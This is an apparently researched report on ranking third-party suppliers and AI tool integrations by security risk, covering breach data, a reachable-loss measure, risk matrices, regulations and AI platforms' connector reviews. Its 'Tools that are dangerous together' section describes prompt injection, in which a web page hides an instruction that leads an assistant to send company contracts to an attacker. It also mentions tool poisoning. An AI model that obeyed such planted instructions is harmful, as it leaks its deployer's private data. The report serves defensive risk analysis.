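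"Third party" covers three situations. Attackers may exploit a flaw or back door in a vendor's software, take data that a vendor stores for the victim, or use a vendor's connection or login to enter the victim's own systems. Verizon places Target in the third group and treats Salesloft Drift as a mixture, because the attackers took tokens from one vendor and used them to copy data held by another.

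The software group is very broad. It includes most of the cases in which attackers exploited a flaw in a product, and such flaws were the way in for 31% of breaches, leaving aside employees' errors and misuse. A company that was slow to patch its firewall can therefore count towards the 48%, even though slow patching has little to do with how closely the company reviewed the firewall's maker. Part of the rise may also come from a change in method, since Verizon collected more data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns, in which one supplier's failure can produce hundreds of victims.

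Results also vary by source. Verizon's figure for healthcare is 32%. *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that vendors that handle patient data were involved in 43% of healthcare breaches in the US health regulator's data for the first half of 2026. The two figures also cover different periods and samples, so neither corrects the other.

The advisory firm Kroll counts affected people instead of affected organisations in its figures for June 2025 to June 2026 (Coker, 2026, *Attacks on Tech Firms Behind Most Third-Party Data Breach Victims*). Of the people whose data was exposed, 69% were exposed through a third party. Technology companies suffered only 6% of the breaches Kroll observed but accounted for 60% of the victims. Finance had 20% of the breaches and 8% of the victims. A firm that set its tiers by how often each industry has a breach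 would put technology suppliers well below banks and miss most of the harm.

In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns that these shares are not probabilities, because an attack enters the data only if it succeeded, somebody noticed it, and the record reached one of Verizon's contributors. The data therefore omit firms that fought off an attack and all the suppliers that caused no trouble.

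Financial regulators in the European Union have data closer to a rate. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms must report major IT incidents, including technical failures as well as attacks. They reported 3,383 for 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). About 29% originated from a third-party provider (*Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). Multiplying 0.18 by 29% gives about 0.05 third-party incidents per firm, or one a year for every 19 firms. This is still a rate per customer, and comparing tiers would require a rate per supplier.

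No public dataset appears to record which tier a victim had assigned to the supplier. The DORA records come closest. The *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024), from the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs), explains that financial firms must keep a register of their IT suppliers, with extra detail, such as a risk assessment, for services that support "critical or important functions". On the incident form, reproduced by Springlex (2025), firms state whether the incident came from a third party. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, uses the register together with the incident reports (FMA, *DORA*).

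Linking the two would let regulators compare suppliers of critical functions with all the others. But the comparison would be biased towards finding more incidents among the critical suppliers, because an incident counts as "major" only if it badly affects systems behind critical or important functions. A theft through a slide-making tool might never qualify. The register also classifies suppliers by the importance of the work they support, which is one of the rankings the cases call into question.

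### Which breaches become well known

People still retell the break-in at Target through its refrigeration contractor more than a decade later, partly because a refrigeration contractor seems an unlikely way in. A break-in through a company that manages networks is less surprising, so people are less likely to retell it. Cases collected because the supplier seemed minor therefore can't show what proportion of break-ins come through minor suppliers.

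Most victims of third-party breaches never become published cases. Black Kite's *2026 Third-Party Breach Report* (2026) counts 136 confirmed third-party breaches for 2025, with 719 publicly named victim companies and about 26,000 more unnamed ones. Black Kite sells supplier monitoring, so it benefits from a large total, but the total comes from the suppliers' own disclosures. Fewer than 3% of these victims are publicly named, and the published accounts that people argue from must come mostly from that group.

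Hindsight also distorts how people judge these cases, because those who know how an attack went tend to think someone should have seen it coming. Target's billing portal served outside suppliers in general, and nothing is known to have singled out Fazio before the theft. A reviewer who wanted to be sure of catching Fazio in 2013 would have had to examine every contractor with a similar login.

Even the people closest to a breach can misjudge a supplier's access, as Salesloft did when it first told customers who was at risk. The supplier's low ranking is also usually a guess that readers make after the breach.

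### Would a closer review have found the flaw?

Fazio is the best case for the second premise. A reviewer who asked about Fazio's security could have learned that it used a free anti-malware program, and Target could have required something better.

How strongly the Drift case counts against tiering depends partly on when a customer reviewed the tool. In September 2025, Salesloft reported the security firm Mandiant's finding that attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took customers' OAuth tokens. A customer that reviewed Drift before March might have noticed weak protection for the tokens but would have found no sign of this intrusion.

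Timing is a problem in the Context.ai case too. The infection that probably started the breach dates from February 2026, but the Vercel employee could have signed up as early as June 2025. A careful review of Context.ai at sign-up might have found nothing wrong with the company. It would still have caught the "Allow All" permission, which was risky from the first day however well Context.ai protected itself.

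The value of a review therefore depends on what the reviewer checks. According to Verizon, many of the prominent cloud incidents of 2025 resulted from logins without a second proof of identity, credentials that nobody had replaced, or accounts with more access than they needed. Some of those faults are in the customer's own settings. The attackers who targeted Snowflake's customers, for example, logged in with stolen customer accounts. Ten minutes checking its own login rules would have helped a customer more than twenty hours studying Snowflake's security.

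A review also helps only if somebody fixes what it finds. Verizon found that half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud systems were still there after almost eight months. Suppliers fixed half of the missing or faulty two-factor logins in about a month, but only 23% of suppliers fixed all of them.

These findings make the 30% in the invented example look high. No published figure shows what share of supplier breaches a full review prevents, and it could be well below 30%.

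### Breaches through suppliers that were plainly critical

Attackers also get in through top-tier tools. Companies and government agencies use SolarWinds' Orion software to monitor their networks. Attackers were inside SolarWinds' systems by September 2019, and they hid a back door in official Orion updates released from early 2020. As many as 18,000 customers installed those updates. Software with that much access to a network would rank near the top on almost any measure.

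Verizon lists two examples that are more recent. Chinese state hackers used a security key stolen from BeyondTrust, whose products control remote access, to get into workstations at the US Treasury. In a long intrusion at F5, which makes equipment that directs and protects network traffic, attackers took source code and details of unpublished flaws. According to Coker, reports emerged in October 2026 that a Chinese state group had entered the cloud systems of ConnectWise, which makes IT management software, and could target its customers from there.

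Nine of the 50 vendors most widely shared by the world's 2,000 largest companies (18%) had a breach in the last year, according to Black Kite (2026). These figures don't establish Black Kite's conclusion that supply chains break at their most connected link rather than their weakest, because large vendors get more attention and their breaches are harder to hide. A breach at a supplier is also much more common than a breach that reaches a given customer. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, found that 98% of organisations had at least one supplier with a breach in the previous two years.

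These cases disprove any general claim that attackers get in through unimportant suppliers, but they are also a problem for defenders of tiering. SolarWinds signed the altered updates with its own digital signature, so a customer that had examined the company and tested an earlier version would very probably have approved the next one. If a full review would miss an attack like that, reviewing the top tier also prevents less than the hours spent on it suggest. SolarWinds is therefore better evidence about the limits of review than about which tier should get more of it.

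### A wrong ranking

The cases do support the narrower argument that a ranking can measure the wrong thing. Unlike the claim that low-tier suppliers are dangerous in general, this argument doesn't require knowing how many of them caused no harm. It is enough to compare a supplier's rank with what the supplier could reach. Drift could read customer records across hundreds of companies, so a customer that put it in a low tier because it was a cheap chat tool would have been making a mistake even if nobody had ever attacked.

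Spending measures what a company would save by cancelling a contract, and business importance measures what would stop if the supplier went offline. Neither measures what an attacker could do with the supplier's access. Suppliers that rank high on these measures often have dangerous access too, as SolarWinds did, which is probably why companies can use such rankings for years without noticing this gap.

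A company can correct a bad ranking and keep its tiers. If 15 of the invented firm's 480 low-tier suppliers had access as broad as the high-tier ones and the same 2% risk, while the other 465 stayed at 0.2%, those 15 would make up 3% of the tier and cause 24% of its expected breaches. Assuming again that a full review prevents 30% of breaches, reviewing the 15 would take 300 hours and prevent 0.09 breaches a year, while reviewing the other 465 would take 9,300 hours and prevent about 0.28. An hour spent on the misplaced suppliers would prevent ten times as many breaches as an hour on the rest, so moving the 15 into the high tier would be a much better use of time than reviewing the whole low tier more closely.

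A defender of tiering can excuse any failure by saying that the supplier was misranked once attackers have used it. A firm can guard against this by recording each supplier's tier and known access in advance. There would be a strong case against tiering itself if suppliers correctly recorded as having narrow access caused serious breaches as often per supplier as those with broad access, or if nobody could measure access beforehand at a reasonable cost.

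The cases differ on whether the access was visible in advance. The permissions of Drift and Context.ai were visible when someone approved them. At Target, the route to the checkout terminals was unclear even after the theft, so a ranking based on access might have missed Fazio too. Any low tier will probably include some suppliers with more access than anyone has noticed. That justifies a brief check of every supplier in the tier, but not a full review of each.

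## What should decide an integration's tier?

A company usually knows what an integration costs, how much the business depends on it, and how many people use it. With some work, it can also find out what data the integration receives, what permissions it holds, whether it can act without a person's confirmation, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how well its supplier has handled security. The same integration would often fall into different tiers depending on which of these eight criteria the company used.

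### Comparing the criteria

Spending is the easiest criterion to look up, but it misses free tools. US bank regulators had planned to treat "significant investment" as a sign that an activity was critical. They dropped the phrase from their 2023 guidance because it was imprecise, according to ICBA (2023), a trade association for community banks.

An integration's importance to the business matters mainly for outages. It affects intrusions only because a company will hesitate to disconnect something it can't work without, and the delay helps the attacker. Anthropic could switch off the business software in the Cathedral test until the supplier fixed it, but it could hardly have done that with the cloud companies that run its models.

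More users mean more tokens to steal and more chances for a mistake, but what those users can access matters more than how many there are. One administrator's OAuth grant can expose more than the grants of 300 trainees, and at Vercel a single employee's grant was enough for a breach.

Data sensitivity is more closely tied to harm, but people tend to judge it by the name of the system. "Customer support cases" sounds mild, even though attackers found passwords in them through Drift. Sensitivity also misses some harms, since a tool that sees nothing confidential can still delete a database.

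Permissions cover both what an integration can read and what it can change, and a company can check them before connecting anything. But a list of permissions covers only the first system an integration connects to. Fazio's permission to send bills to Target looked narrow because the list didn't show which other systems could be reached through the billing system.

An integration that can pay or delete without confirmation can do harm faster. A confirmation prompt in the AI application helps if someone has tricked the model, but an attacker with a stolen token can bypass the prompt by sending requests straight to the service, as the attackers who used Drift's tokens did. *Securing the Integration Protocol*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, recommends that the server or a gateway enforce permissions whatever the model requests. A reviewer should therefore give credit for a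 confirmation step only if something outside the AI application enforces it.

The tier should depend partly on whether the company can undo the harm the integration might cause. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recall a sent email. Read-only access is a poor reason for a low tier, since nobody can undo the theft of a customer list.

A supplier's record helps estimate how likely a compromise is, but not how much damage it would do, and new suppliers have no record. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, the 2023 guidance for US banks, warns that past experience with a supplier is no substitute for examining it. A bad record is a good reason to raise an integration's tier, but a clean one is only a weak reason to lower it, because attackers may already be inside the supplier's systems, as they were at SolarWinds for months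 before the first altered update.

### Reachable loss

Data, permissions, actions allowed without confirmation, and reversibility each describe part of what an attacker could do after taking over an integration. Reachable loss combines all four and includes every system the attacker could reach through the integration.

To estimate it, a reviewer starts with the systems that the integration's own credentials open. The reviewer then looks inside those systems for anything that opens others, such as a stored password, a network connection or a mailbox that receives password-reset links, and adds those systems to the list. The search goes on until it turns up nothing new. For each system on the list, the reviewer estimates the harm (*L*) and the chance (*p*) that an attacker who controlled the integration would get that far:

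reachable loss = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*L*ₙ

Setting every *p* to 1 gives the worst case.

A hypothetical tool posts outage notices in a company's chat and can read one channel. Theft of that channel's messages would cost the company $20,000. The reviewer thinks a break-in at the company's database would cost $5 million, and that there is a 10% chance somebody has pasted a working database password into the channel. The reachable loss is $20,000 plus 10% of $5 million, or $520,000. About 96% of that comes from the database, which the tool has no permission to use.

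The main argument for ranking by reachable loss is that it measures what the attackers exploited at Target, through Drift and at Vercel. It also gives employees who want a tool approved quickly a reason to give up permissions, which lowers both the tier and the danger. Most of the information comes from the deployer's own systems, so the estimate depends less on a supplier's questionnaire answers.

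The main argument against ranking integrations by what they can reach is that reach is hard to measure. At Target, the attackers' route was unclear even after the theft. Reviewers also tend to underestimate reach, because they overlook real routes more often than they imagine false ones. If a company's internal network has few barriers, nearly every integration can reach nearly everything, so the ranking doesn't distinguish between them. That result would at least show that the company needs to build some barriers before it hires more reviewers.

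Reachable loss also doesn't account for how likely a compromise is, so a tool from a careful supplier can score the same as one from a developer who ignores vulnerability reports. It leaves out ordinary outages, and it includes harm to outsiders, such as the organisations that AI models entered during security tests, only if the company chooses to count their losses.

The measurement problem is less serious for setting tiers than for setting an insurance premium. A company with three tiers needs only a rough estimate of losses, which can range from a few thousand dollars to tens of millions. An estimate that is off by a factor of three will often still put an integration in the right tier. A company can also check a sample of its estimates by giving a tester an integration's credentials and a day to find out what they can be used to reach. Cathedral's test of Anthropic was a larger version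 of this.

Reachable loss is therefore the best main criterion, despite its gaps. The supplier's record can raise an integration's tier, and business importance belongs in a separate list used to plan for outages. If nobody has worked out what an integration can reach, it should not go in the lowest tier by default.

### Three tools in two orders

A hypothetical company has three integrations. The first lets sales staff ask an assistant about the customer database. It can read each customer's name, employer and subscription plan but can't change anything. The second is a coding assistant that reads the company's source code and proposes changes, which a person must approve. The third is a meeting-notes tool that needs only calendars and recordings but has full access to 60 employees' mailboxes, including permission to send email.

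The company measures a tool's business importance by what a day without it would cost. To estimate reachable loss, it assumes a break-in to its live systems would cost $8 million. An attacker could reach those systems through the coding assistant by slipping a malicious change past the approver, or through the notes tool by requesting password resets and reading the reset emails. All the figures are invented.

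| | Customer-database connector | Coding assistant | Meeting-notes tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a day's outage | $40,000 | $15,000 | $500 |
| **Rank by importance** | **1** | **2** | **3** |
| Harm in the systems it opens directly | $400,000 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Chance of reaching the live systems | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Expected harm there | $0 | $800,000 | $3,200,000 |
| Reachable loss | $400,000 | $1,300,000 | $4,700,000 |
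| **Rank by reachable loss** | **3** | **2** | **1** |

The order reverses completely. The 40% is the least reliable number in the table, but the notes tool would stay first even if that figure were zero, because the mail alone is worth $1.5 million. In the worst case, where access to the live systems is certain, the notes tool comes to $9.5 million and the coding assistant to $8.5 million. The order stays the same, but the gap is too small to matter.

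The ranking depends on these particular permissions. A connector that could read payment details or change records might well come first. Limiting the notes tool to calendars and recordings would end its access to the live systems and prevent most of the direct harm it could do. An administrator could make that change in minutes, and it would probably achieve more than a 20-hour review of the supplier.

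### Tools that are dangerous together

Suppose a company is reviewing two tools, one that reads public web pages and one that opens the company's contracts and shares them with outside law firms. The web reader has no access to company data. The contract tool only handles documents written by the company's own staff, so a stranger can't use it to put instructions in front of the model. A reviewer could reasonably give each tool a low or middle tier. But if one assistant has both, a web page can carry a hidden instruction to send the contracts to an attacker's address, and the model may follow it. This is *combination risk*, danger that exists only when tools are combined.

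Three abilities make this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people, and a way to send information out. Sojan (2026) uses their common name, the "lethal trifecta", in *7 MCP Risks CISOs Should Consider and How to Prepare*, written for the security vendor Darktrace. Some tools have all three on their own. The meeting-notes tool can read private mail, receive messages from strangers and send replies, so one hostile email might be enough to steal private data.

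A company that assigns tiers tool by tool misses combination risk because each review covers only one tool. Reviewing every combination is impossible, since 500 integrations make 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three. But reviewers can record whether each tool has each of the three abilities, which takes 1,500 yes-or-no answers. Software can then check whether each assistant's tools together have all three. If they do, the company treats the whole assistant as a high-tier integration or removes a tool.

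The company should assign the labels carefully, because even a tool that only fetches web pages can send information out if a model puts private text into the address it requests. A tool that writes to a shared document or invites outsiders to a meeting can also send information out. Sojan also points out that agents can share a tool server or a store of context, so hostile text that one agent reads may reach another. When agents share either one, the company should check their combined tools.

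A strict version of this check would be impractical because it would put nearly all useful assistants in the top tier. Most of them need private data, read something from outside and communicate with somebody. The check still shows which tool gives an assistant the last of these three capabilities. It also catches changes that a review of individual tools would miss, such as when an employee adds a web reader, harmless on its own, to an assistant that the company approved months ago.

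### Scores and risk matrices

Many companies combine their criteria into a score. The simplest method, averaging, lets harmless qualities cancel out dangerous ones. Suppose the invented company scores its tools from 1 to 5 on all eight criteria. The notes tool gets 5 for data and permissions, 4 for unconfirmed and irreversible actions, 2 for its number of users and its supplier's record, and 1 for money and importance, an average of 3. The connector gets 5 for money and importance, 4 for users, 3 for data and irreversible actions, and 2 for permissions, unconfirmed actions and its supplier's record, an average of 3.25. The notes tool ranks below the connector, even though it scored 5 on the two criteria that matter most to an attacker.

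Another common method is the *risk matrix*, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox's mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Very different risks can get the same rating because everything inside a cell counts as equal. For example, if the top severity band is "over $1 million", equally likely losses of $1.1 million and $50 million get the same rating.

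A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Cox illustrates this with a two-by-two grid, in which likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and a risk's true size is their product. A risk is "high" if both numbers are above 0.5, "low" if neither is, and "medium" otherwise. Suppose the most severe risks are also the rarest, so that the two numbers add up to 0.75. A risk with 0.375 for each is rated "low", and its size is about 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is rated "medium", and its size is 0.035. Every "low" risk in this set is larger than every "medium" one, so a company would rank them more accurately at random than by using the matrix.

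Integrations could follow this pattern if big suppliers hold the broadest access and also defend it best, but it is unclear whether they do. The problem also arises outside constructed cases. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example about fuel leaks, in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two hazards in the wrong order.

A well-designed matrix avoids the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains when a matrix's ratings agree with the underlying numbers. At a minimum, every top-rated risk should be larger than every bottom-rated one. This requires medium cells between the two ratings, so that no top-rated cell shares an edge with a bottom-rated cell. Even then, a medium risk can be larger than a top-rated one, because the guarantee only covers comparisons between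 top and bottom.

Practitioners who use matrices accept much of this. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, lists Cox's objections but argues that a matrix prompts useful discussion, keeps a workshop on track and makes people's priorities somewhat more consistent. In a later reply to the critics, Talbot agrees with most of their findings but objects that they study the matrix apart from the information people put into it. Talbot compares this to testing a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't show how people use the drug.

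This defence is fairly good for a workshop where ten people discuss fifteen risks, because they can notice and change an absurd rating. It is much weaker for tiering, where employees may fill in a form for each of 500 integrations and software assigns the tier without discussion. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that also sells risk software, recommends spending less time on whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more on mapping how an accident could happen and which safeguards would stop it. For an integration, that would mean tracing where its access leads.

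### Simple rules

A company can also replace scores with rules, such as requiring full review for any integration with write access to production, the live systems that customers use. Two people who apply this rule will usually get the same answer, and a developer can work out the result before asking for approval. Nobody has to guess how likely an attack is. Sojan similarly recommends classifying MCP agents as high-risk if they interact with production or sensitive data.

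The production rule would do badly on the three invented tools. The connector can't write anything, and the notes tool never touches production. The coding assistant only proposes changes, so the answer depends on whether a proposal counts as write access. At most one of the three would get a full review, and it would not be the one with the largest reachable loss. The company therefore needs rules about reading and sending too. It might require a full review for any integration that meets one of these conditions:

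- It can change live systems, or propose changes to the code that runs on them.
- It can read a whole mailbox, file store or customer database.
- It can pay, delete or send messages outside the company, and nothing outside the AI application checks the action.
- It gives an assistant the last of the three abilities that make data theft possible.

The coding assistant and the notes tool would now get a full review, and the connector, which reads only three fields, would not. Drift and Context.ai would have met the second condition because of how much they could read. Fazio would probably have met none of the conditions, since its login was supposed to give access only to a billing system.

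A rule for assigning tiers can be too broad. About 65% of the tool downloads in Stein's data were of tools that change something, so a rule requiring full review for any kind of write access would catch most of what people install. A rule can also be so specific that someone can avoid full review by splitting one powerful tool into two that each pass. Rules also don't set the order of reviews. If 60 integrations meet the condition for full review and the company has time for 30, it still needs an estimate of reachable loss to choose among them. So it is probably best to assign tiers by rule and use rough estimates to order the reviews in the top tier.

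### What official frameworks mean by "critical"

A supplier can be called "critical" because it is hard to replace or because it would be dangerous if compromised. The meeting-notes tool is easy to replace but dangerous if compromised. A payroll program on an isolated computer may be hard to replace and of little use to an attacker. Official frameworks lean towards the first meaning, though several include some of the second.

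#### NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to supplier risk, SP 800-161, titled *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations*. The current edition (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) includes updates to November 2024. In December 2025, NIST added a form to help organisations decide what a supplier assessment should cover.

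The guide's plans focus on what is critical to an organisation's mission or business, which mostly means what the organisation depends on. But after a 2021 presidential order on cybersecurity, NIST also defined critical software by what it can do. Software qualifies if, for example, it runs with elevated privileges or controls access to data. NIST tells federal agencies to take suppliers of such software into account when they group their suppliers. This definition is close to "dangerous if compromised", and a cheap tool can meet it.

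One goal of NIST's voluntary *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2024) is for organisations to know their suppliers and prioritise them by criticality. NIST's accompanying examples suggest judging criticality by the sensitivity of the data a supplier holds, its access to the organisation's systems and its importance to the organisation's mission. The first two relate to how much damage a compromised supplier could do. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how to weigh the three criteria.

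#### US banks

The 2023 guidance for US banks calls for closer oversight of suppliers that support "critical activities". An activity may be critical if the bank would face significant risk when the supplier "fails to meet expectations", or if the activity could significantly affect customers or the bank's finances or operations. Either an outage or a theft of customer records could fit that description. Each bank decides which of its activities qualify. The Federal Reserve text lists access to a bank's systems and data as something to consider in planning and due diligence, but not as a characteristic of a critical activity. It also says that a supplier relationship can exist without a contract or payment, so a free tool that one employee signs up for can count.

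On 11 September 2026, the regulators proposed replacing this guidance. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the proposal drops "critical activities" and asks banks to focus on "higher-risk" relationships. A relationship is higher-risk if its disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of the law, or if its disruption is reasonably likely and could materially harm the bank's financial condition. Basing the test on disruption shifts it towards outages. An attacker who secretly copies data through a supplier's token causes no disruption, at least until someone discovers the theft.

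The proposal would also relax the expectation that banks list all their suppliers, letting them decide against extensive lists of relationships that pose limited risk, such as those for clerical tasks or office support. That seems sensible for a supplier with no access to the bank's systems. But a bank that judged by the type of work might leave out a note-taking assistant or a contractor like Fazio, and would then have no record to consult after learning that the supplier had been breached.

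The regulators have extended the comment deadline to 16 December 2026 (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026), so the wording of the proposed guidance may change. The 2023 guidance stays in place until the regulators finalize the new version, and neither version is binding.

#### The European Union

DORA, the EU's binding law on IT risk in finance, uses "critical" at two levels. Each financial firm first identifies its own "critical or important functions". These are functions whose disruption would materially impair the firm's finances or the soundness or continuity of its services, according to the definition reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The definition also covers functions whose "defective or failed performance" would put the financial firm in breach of its legal obligations. This may cover some security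 compromises, since a supplier that leaks customer records has arguably performed defectively. But the financial firm starts from the function rather than the supplier's access, so a tool with broad permissions and a trivial job can fall outside the definition.

EU supervisors then designate some IT providers as critical for the whole financial sector. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets the tests. The provider must support critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms in at least one category, such as banks or insurers, and those firms must hold 10% or more of the category's assets. It must also serve enough of the firms that supervisors consider systemically important. Finally, at least 10% of the firms in a category must either have no alternative provider with enough capacity or find it very difficult to move to one.

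Supervisors examine a provider further only if it passes all of these tests, and the later stage considers how badly firms would suffer if the service stopped. A provider that firms could easily replace therefore can't qualify, however much data it could read. A sales chat tool like Drift would almost certainly have failed. That result fits the regulation's purpose, which is to stop one provider's failure from spreading through the financial system, but it would be a mistake for a bank to reuse the list as a ranking of where attackers might get in.

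Supervisors designated the first 19 providers on 18 November 2025. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data-centre and telecommunications companies (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). Many of these would also rank high on reachable loss, because they hold so much of their customers' data. Newer EU guidelines also focus on continuity. Hodge (2026), in *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms*, describes them as helping large banks when an important IT provider has an outage or when they lose a supplier of critical services.

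Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The duty depends on what the finished system is for, and the Act has no list of critical suppliers. A harmless date-formatting tool in a hiring system is therefore covered, while a tool in an ordinary office assistant may not be, even if it can access every mailbox. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start of the rules for high-risk systems. The start would move from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest for those in regulated products.

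Article 25 exempts suppliers who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. Individual developers publish many tool servers this way, so a company that builds on one can't rely on the Act to obtain answers about the code.

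## How do AI platforms sort the tools they list?

AI platforms are as short of reviewers as their customers are, so most of them examine some tools more closely than others. Anthropic focuses on the tools its users find most useful, Google focuses on the apps that request the most access, and Microsoft focuses on suppliers that apply for an audit. OpenAI reviews every listing before publication, and the official MCP registry checks little more than who owns a name. A deployer relying on one of these reviews needs to find out what the platform tested, because similar labels can reflect very different amounts of review.

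### Anthropic: closer review for useful tools

When a developer submits a tool server to Anthropic's Connectors Directory, Anthropic scans it automatically for policy violations and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. The skills marketplace ClawHub also relies on automated scanning. According to Anthropic's checklist for developers, an automated assessment picks out listings that are "highly useful to Claude users", and Anthropic may then give them a slower "Verified" review, in which reviewers run a functional test of each tool. Developers can't apply for this review. The checklist doesn't define "useful", but the directory ranks listings by usage, so usage is probably a factor.

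A functional test finds tools that fail or don't match their descriptions. It is much less likely to find a carelessly stored password on the developer's server. Anthropic tells users that verification "isn't a security audit" and that a developer can change a connector's tools after the review.

Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same capabilities and access as any other connector's, except that only Verified connectors can show embedded websites inside Claude or use certain entry points. Before users connect a Community connector, Claude shows them a reminder that Anthropic hasn't reviewed it in depth. Users can skip the directory by adding any server's address as a "Custom" connector, which Anthropic doesn't review.

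Claude can recommend any listing in chat, whatever its label, according to Anthropic's description of the directory in October 2026. So Claude can suggest a connector that has passed only an automated scan.

Some rules apply to both labels. Anthropic's directory policy bans software that moves money or that extracts data from Claude's memory and chat history. It also bans hidden instructions in tool descriptions, which should stop some tool poisoning. Any tool that can both read and write fails the checklist, so a developer must split it into separate tools. Users can then allow reading without allowing writing.

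#### When the labels arrived

The two-label system is recent. On 19 April 2026, Anthropic still promised "one review process for everyone", with no preferred connectors and no faster track. By 27 June, Anthropic's *Connector verification* described the Verified, Community and Custom labels.

The directory grew quickly around the same time. Anthropic's *Observability for developers building connectors* reported over 300 third-party connectors on 8 June, and its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 950 servers on 28 July. Listing new servers by default would explain much of that growth, but Anthropic had also just made it possible to submit a server from within Claude.

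Anthropic has since changed what it says the checkmark means. In June it said it had reviewed Verified connectors "for quality and security". On 12 July, Anthropic's *Connectors directory* still said the review covered security, reliability and compatibility. By 23 October the same page said that verification is not a security audit. It is unclear whether the review changed or only the description. A company that approved a connector in July because of its checkmark may have relied on a claim that Anthropic no longer makes.

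### OpenAI: a review for every listing

OpenAI lists plugins, which can contain a tool server, skills or both, in a directory shared by ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires developers to first verify a personal or business identity and prove they control the server's domain by placing a token there. They then supply a test account, a video, five requests the plugin should handle and three it should decline. Anthropic's directory doesn't require proof of domain ownership, although its policy says developers must own or control the addresses their software connects to.

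A review team decides whether to approve the plugin, but OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* says only that OpenAI "may perform automated scans or manual reviews". A listing therefore doesn't show how much of the plugin a person examined. The common reasons for rejection, which give some idea of what the review catches, include logins that don't work, wrong answers to the test requests, personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention, and tools whose labels don't match their behaviour. The published requirements don't mention reading the server's source code.

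Popularity has a different effect at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Plugins that prove useful and satisfy users may get a better place in the directory or be suggested in ChatGPT, but the published rules don't guarantee them a closer review. The rules do provide for extra review of plugins that embed web pages, because reviewers have to work out what those pages do and who controls them.

OpenAI bans some of the most dangerous kinds of access. Its *Plugin guidelines* forbid plugins from collecting payment-card data, protected health information, government identifiers or passwords. They also exclude unofficial connectors to other companies' services, which would rule out several of the popular servers that Rosenblat and colleagues found.

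A company can still connect a server that OpenAI hasn't reviewed. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, the person adding the server must tick a box accepting the risk. Only an administrator or owner can publish it to colleagues, and OpenAI makes the company responsible for vetting it. ChatGPT keeps a fixed copy of the server's tool list until an administrator approves changes. For plugins in the public directory, OpenAI approves most tool changes through automated checks.

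### Google: closer review for more access

An app needs an OAuth grant to read someone's Gmail or Google Drive, and how closely Google reviews the app depends on the scopes (permissions) it requests. All apps that request data go through brand verification, which confirms the app's name, logo and domain and takes two or three days. For "sensitive" scopes, Google also checks that the app isn't deceptive and requests no more than it needs.

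The strictest review is for "restricted" scopes, which give wide access to a user's data. Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires the developer to explain why narrower scopes wouldn't be enough and record a video of the app using each scope it requests. Only certain types of app qualify. If the app can access the data from or through a server, an outside assessor approved by Google must also examine its security at least once a year. Leviathan Security's *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)* describes an assessment that covers 14 categories and reserves testing by an authorised laboratory for apps with high risk profiles.

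An app must pass this verification before it can request restricted scopes from the general public, unless it qualifies for an exception. The exceptions cover apps for personal use, apps still in testing, and apps that a company builds for its own staff. A script that an employee writes to read colleagues' mail could therefore hold restricted scopes without Google's review, though the company's own administrator might have to approve it.

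Context.ai's office suite probably fell under the strictest rule, because users gave it broad access to their Google accounts. If so, its developer would have had to explain to Google why a tool for making slides needed that much access.

### Microsoft: closer review for suppliers that apply

Microsoft offers developers of apps and agents for Microsoft 365 three levels of checking. In publisher verification, Microsoft confirms that the publisher is a real organisation. In publisher attestation, the developer answers questions covering more than 80 factors, such as how the app stores data. Microsoft says most developers can finish this in an hour or less. It also says it "does not independently verify" the answers, though its analysts check them for inconsistencies and broken links. All apps for Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting product, must complete attestation, so completing it is weak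 evidence of how secure an app is.

Certification, the highest level, is much closer to a full review. Microsoft requires evidence about the supplier's systems and, for most apps, a report on a break-in test run by an independent company in the past 12 months. Analysts first study diagrams of the systems and data flows, and the developer then has 60 days to prove that each required control works. An app fails automatically if it requests more permissions than it needs, as the invented meeting-notes tool does, or if the supplier's administrators can log in without a second proof of identity.

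Certification also covers any system connected to the app's systems, unless the supplier has separated the two well enough that one can't compromise the other. This scope resembles an estimate of reachable loss, but it includes only the supplier's systems, so a certified app can still lead an attacker to a password that a customer left in a support case.

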